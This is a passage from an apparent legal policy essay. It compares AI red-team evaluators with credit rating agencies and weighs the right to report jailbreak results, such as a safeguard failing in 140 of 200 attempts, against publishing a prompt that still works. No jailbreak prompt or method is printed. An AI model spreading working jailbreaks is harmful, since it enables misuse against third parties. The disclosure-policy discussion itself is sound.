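Moody's was a dominant company, and the school district needed its approval to borrow cheaply. A graduate student with a chatbot account has no such leverage over OpenAI, so rules written to restrain powerful agencies could burden her for little benefit. Registration and limits on revenue therefore make sense only for large commercial evaluators. These requirements would become more important if laws or major customers began to require a good score, much as financial regulations have long relied on credit ratings.

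The risks of publication also differ. An unfavorable rating can do real harm, and may even make a default more likely by raising the borrower's interest costs, but it does not show anyone how to steal from the borrower. A published jailbreak may show thousands of people how to misuse a model, and the victims may have no connection to the developer or the evaluator. The reasoning in *Jefferson County* therefore supports a right to report that a safeguard failed in 140 of 200 attempts, but offers much weaker support for publishing the prompt that defeated it while the prompt still works.
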